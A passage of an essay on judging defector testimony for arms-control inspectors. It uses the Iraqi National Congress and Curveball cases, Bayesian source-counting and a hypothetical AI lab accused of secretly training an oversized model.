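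Some of the INC's information was accurate. Orton (2019), in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, is sympathetic to the group and draws on a 2006 Senate committee report. He points out that the INC's sources were largely accurate about Iraq's internal security services and helped American forces avoid bombing hospitals. One source knew a lot about ordinary military sites and told his questioners he was unsure about weapons facilities, but analysts circulated their own guesses as if he had made them. The commission also found that Curveball had no connection to the INC, and that INC sources had little effect on the overall assessments.

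Paul Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* gives a harsher assessment, based on the same Senate report. It describes an INC source who claimed to have visited a new nuclear facility. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency came to believe he had never been there, and some officials thought someone else might have given him the details. Both assessments can be right, because a defector who knows one subject well may repeat rumours about another. Inspectors should therefore judge a defector's claims one by one.

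Paying for information can affect the buyer's judgement as well as the seller's. The Independent reports that the United States paid more than $1 million for information from Iraqi National Congress (INC) defectors, which a Pentagon review found of little or no use. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress* (2008), the State Department decided in 2002 to stop funding the INC's intelligence programme. A senior Pentagon official said the deputy national security adviser did not want to lose one of the few sources on Iraq when war was possible. The Pentagon then took over the programme. An inspectorate with only one informant inside a closed country would face the same temptation to overlook that informant's faults.

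Honest defectors may also mislead inspectors by repeating hearsay or by agreeing with whatever the interviewer suggests. When Kamel said that Iraq had put biological agents in very few missile warheads, the chief inspector asked, "25?" Kamel said yes. Iraq did have 25 such warheads, but his answer was hardly independent evidence of the number, because the inspector had suggested it. If the inspector had asked how many there were, Kamel might have given a different number or none.

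### One source or two

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that the invented lab is doing forbidden research at a second site, and a defector says that it is. Someone in her position would say so 80% of the time if it were true, and 40% of the time if it were not, because of rumours, a grudge or the hope of a visa. The probability of a violation is then

P = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

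The table shows how this changes with other sources of the same quality.

| What the inspectors hear | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| One defector reports it | 18% |
| Two defectors report it independently | 31% |
| Two defectors report it, but one is repeating the other | 18% |
| One defector files ten reports, and inspectors wrongly treat them as independent | 99% |
| One defector says there is no violation | 4% |

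The last row assumes that every defector either reports a violation or denies one. A denial then divides the odds of a violation by three, while an accusation only doubles them. A denial from a source who tends to accuse is more informative than an accusation, which is another reason to take the second half of Kamel's account seriously. This reasoning would not apply to a defector the lab had sent to reassure the inspectors.

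It can be hard to know which row applies. Jehl (2004), in *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures*, reports that analysts were generally not told when defectors had links to exile groups. Analysts could also mistake one person described in two ways for two people. An inspectorate should give each source a permanent number and record who introduced them and which other sources they know.

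Records can help more than extra witnesses. Suppose inspectors would find a particular purchase record 90% of the time if the first defector's story were true, but only 10% of the time if it were false. Finding it would raise the probability that the story is true from 18% to 67%, slightly more than three more independent defectors would. But the record has to bear on the violation itself. Curveball's supporters pointed out that buildings he described existed. The CIA officer who distrusted him replied that this showed only that he had been there.

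### Checking a departing AI researcher

Suppose a researcher leaves the invented lab in May and joins a competitor abroad. She tells the inspectorate that in March the lab's research agents used an undeclared cluster to train a model above the treaty's size limit.

Inspectors should insist on questioning the defector themselves. If the government sheltering her sends only summaries, inspectors can use them to decide where to look but should not base a finding on them. They also need to know how she learned about the run she reported. She may be able to describe the whole process if she submitted part of the job, but if she heard about it from a colleague, inspectors need to question that colleague.

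Interviewers should then ask for dates and small facts that others can check, such as which week the run started, who was on call and what failed. The date Curveball gave for the accident eventually helped to expose him, whereas the technical detail in his story had persuaded analysts to believe it. Technical detail is even less trustworthy now because an AI model can supply it.

Before looking at any records, inspectors should list what they expect to find, as they did for run 17. If the defector is telling the truth, badge records should place her in the building on the days she describes, the lab should have bought chips that don't appear in its declaration, and electricity use at the address she gives should have risen in March. A missing entry in the lab's own logs would not prove her wrong. But if electricity use was flat and the building had no suitable power connection, inspectors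 should lower their estimate of how likely her account is to be true. The analysts who explained away the wall left themselves almost no way to discover that Curveball was lying.

Her new employer would benefit if inspectors stopped the old lab's work. Inspectors should ask who suggested that she come forward, who pays her lawyer, whether her pay or shares depend on the outcome, and whether anyone at the new company helped with her statement. Any such interest is a reason to check her story more carefully, but it doesn't make the story false. Defectors without such an interest can also give false accounts, as Curveball did with no exile group behind him.

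A second interviewer, who has not read the first one's notes, should ask the defector to tell the whole story again from the beginning. Comparing recordings of the two interviews would show which claims she had added, and inspectors could ask whom she had spoken to in between. The second interviewer should know frontier research well. Orton describes an INC source who claimed to be a nuclear engineer but could not discuss advanced mathematics and talked about types of reactor that don't exist. When the questions got difficult, he went to the bathroom and came back claiming to remember more. Once he seemed to be reading notes. The Pentagon's questioners quickly recognised him as a fabricator and issued no reports from him.

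If inspectors come to doubt a defector, they should attach a warning to her original statement and to every document that relies on it. The Pentagon issued its warning about a source who had fabricated information as a separate notice, so analysts had to remember that it existed.
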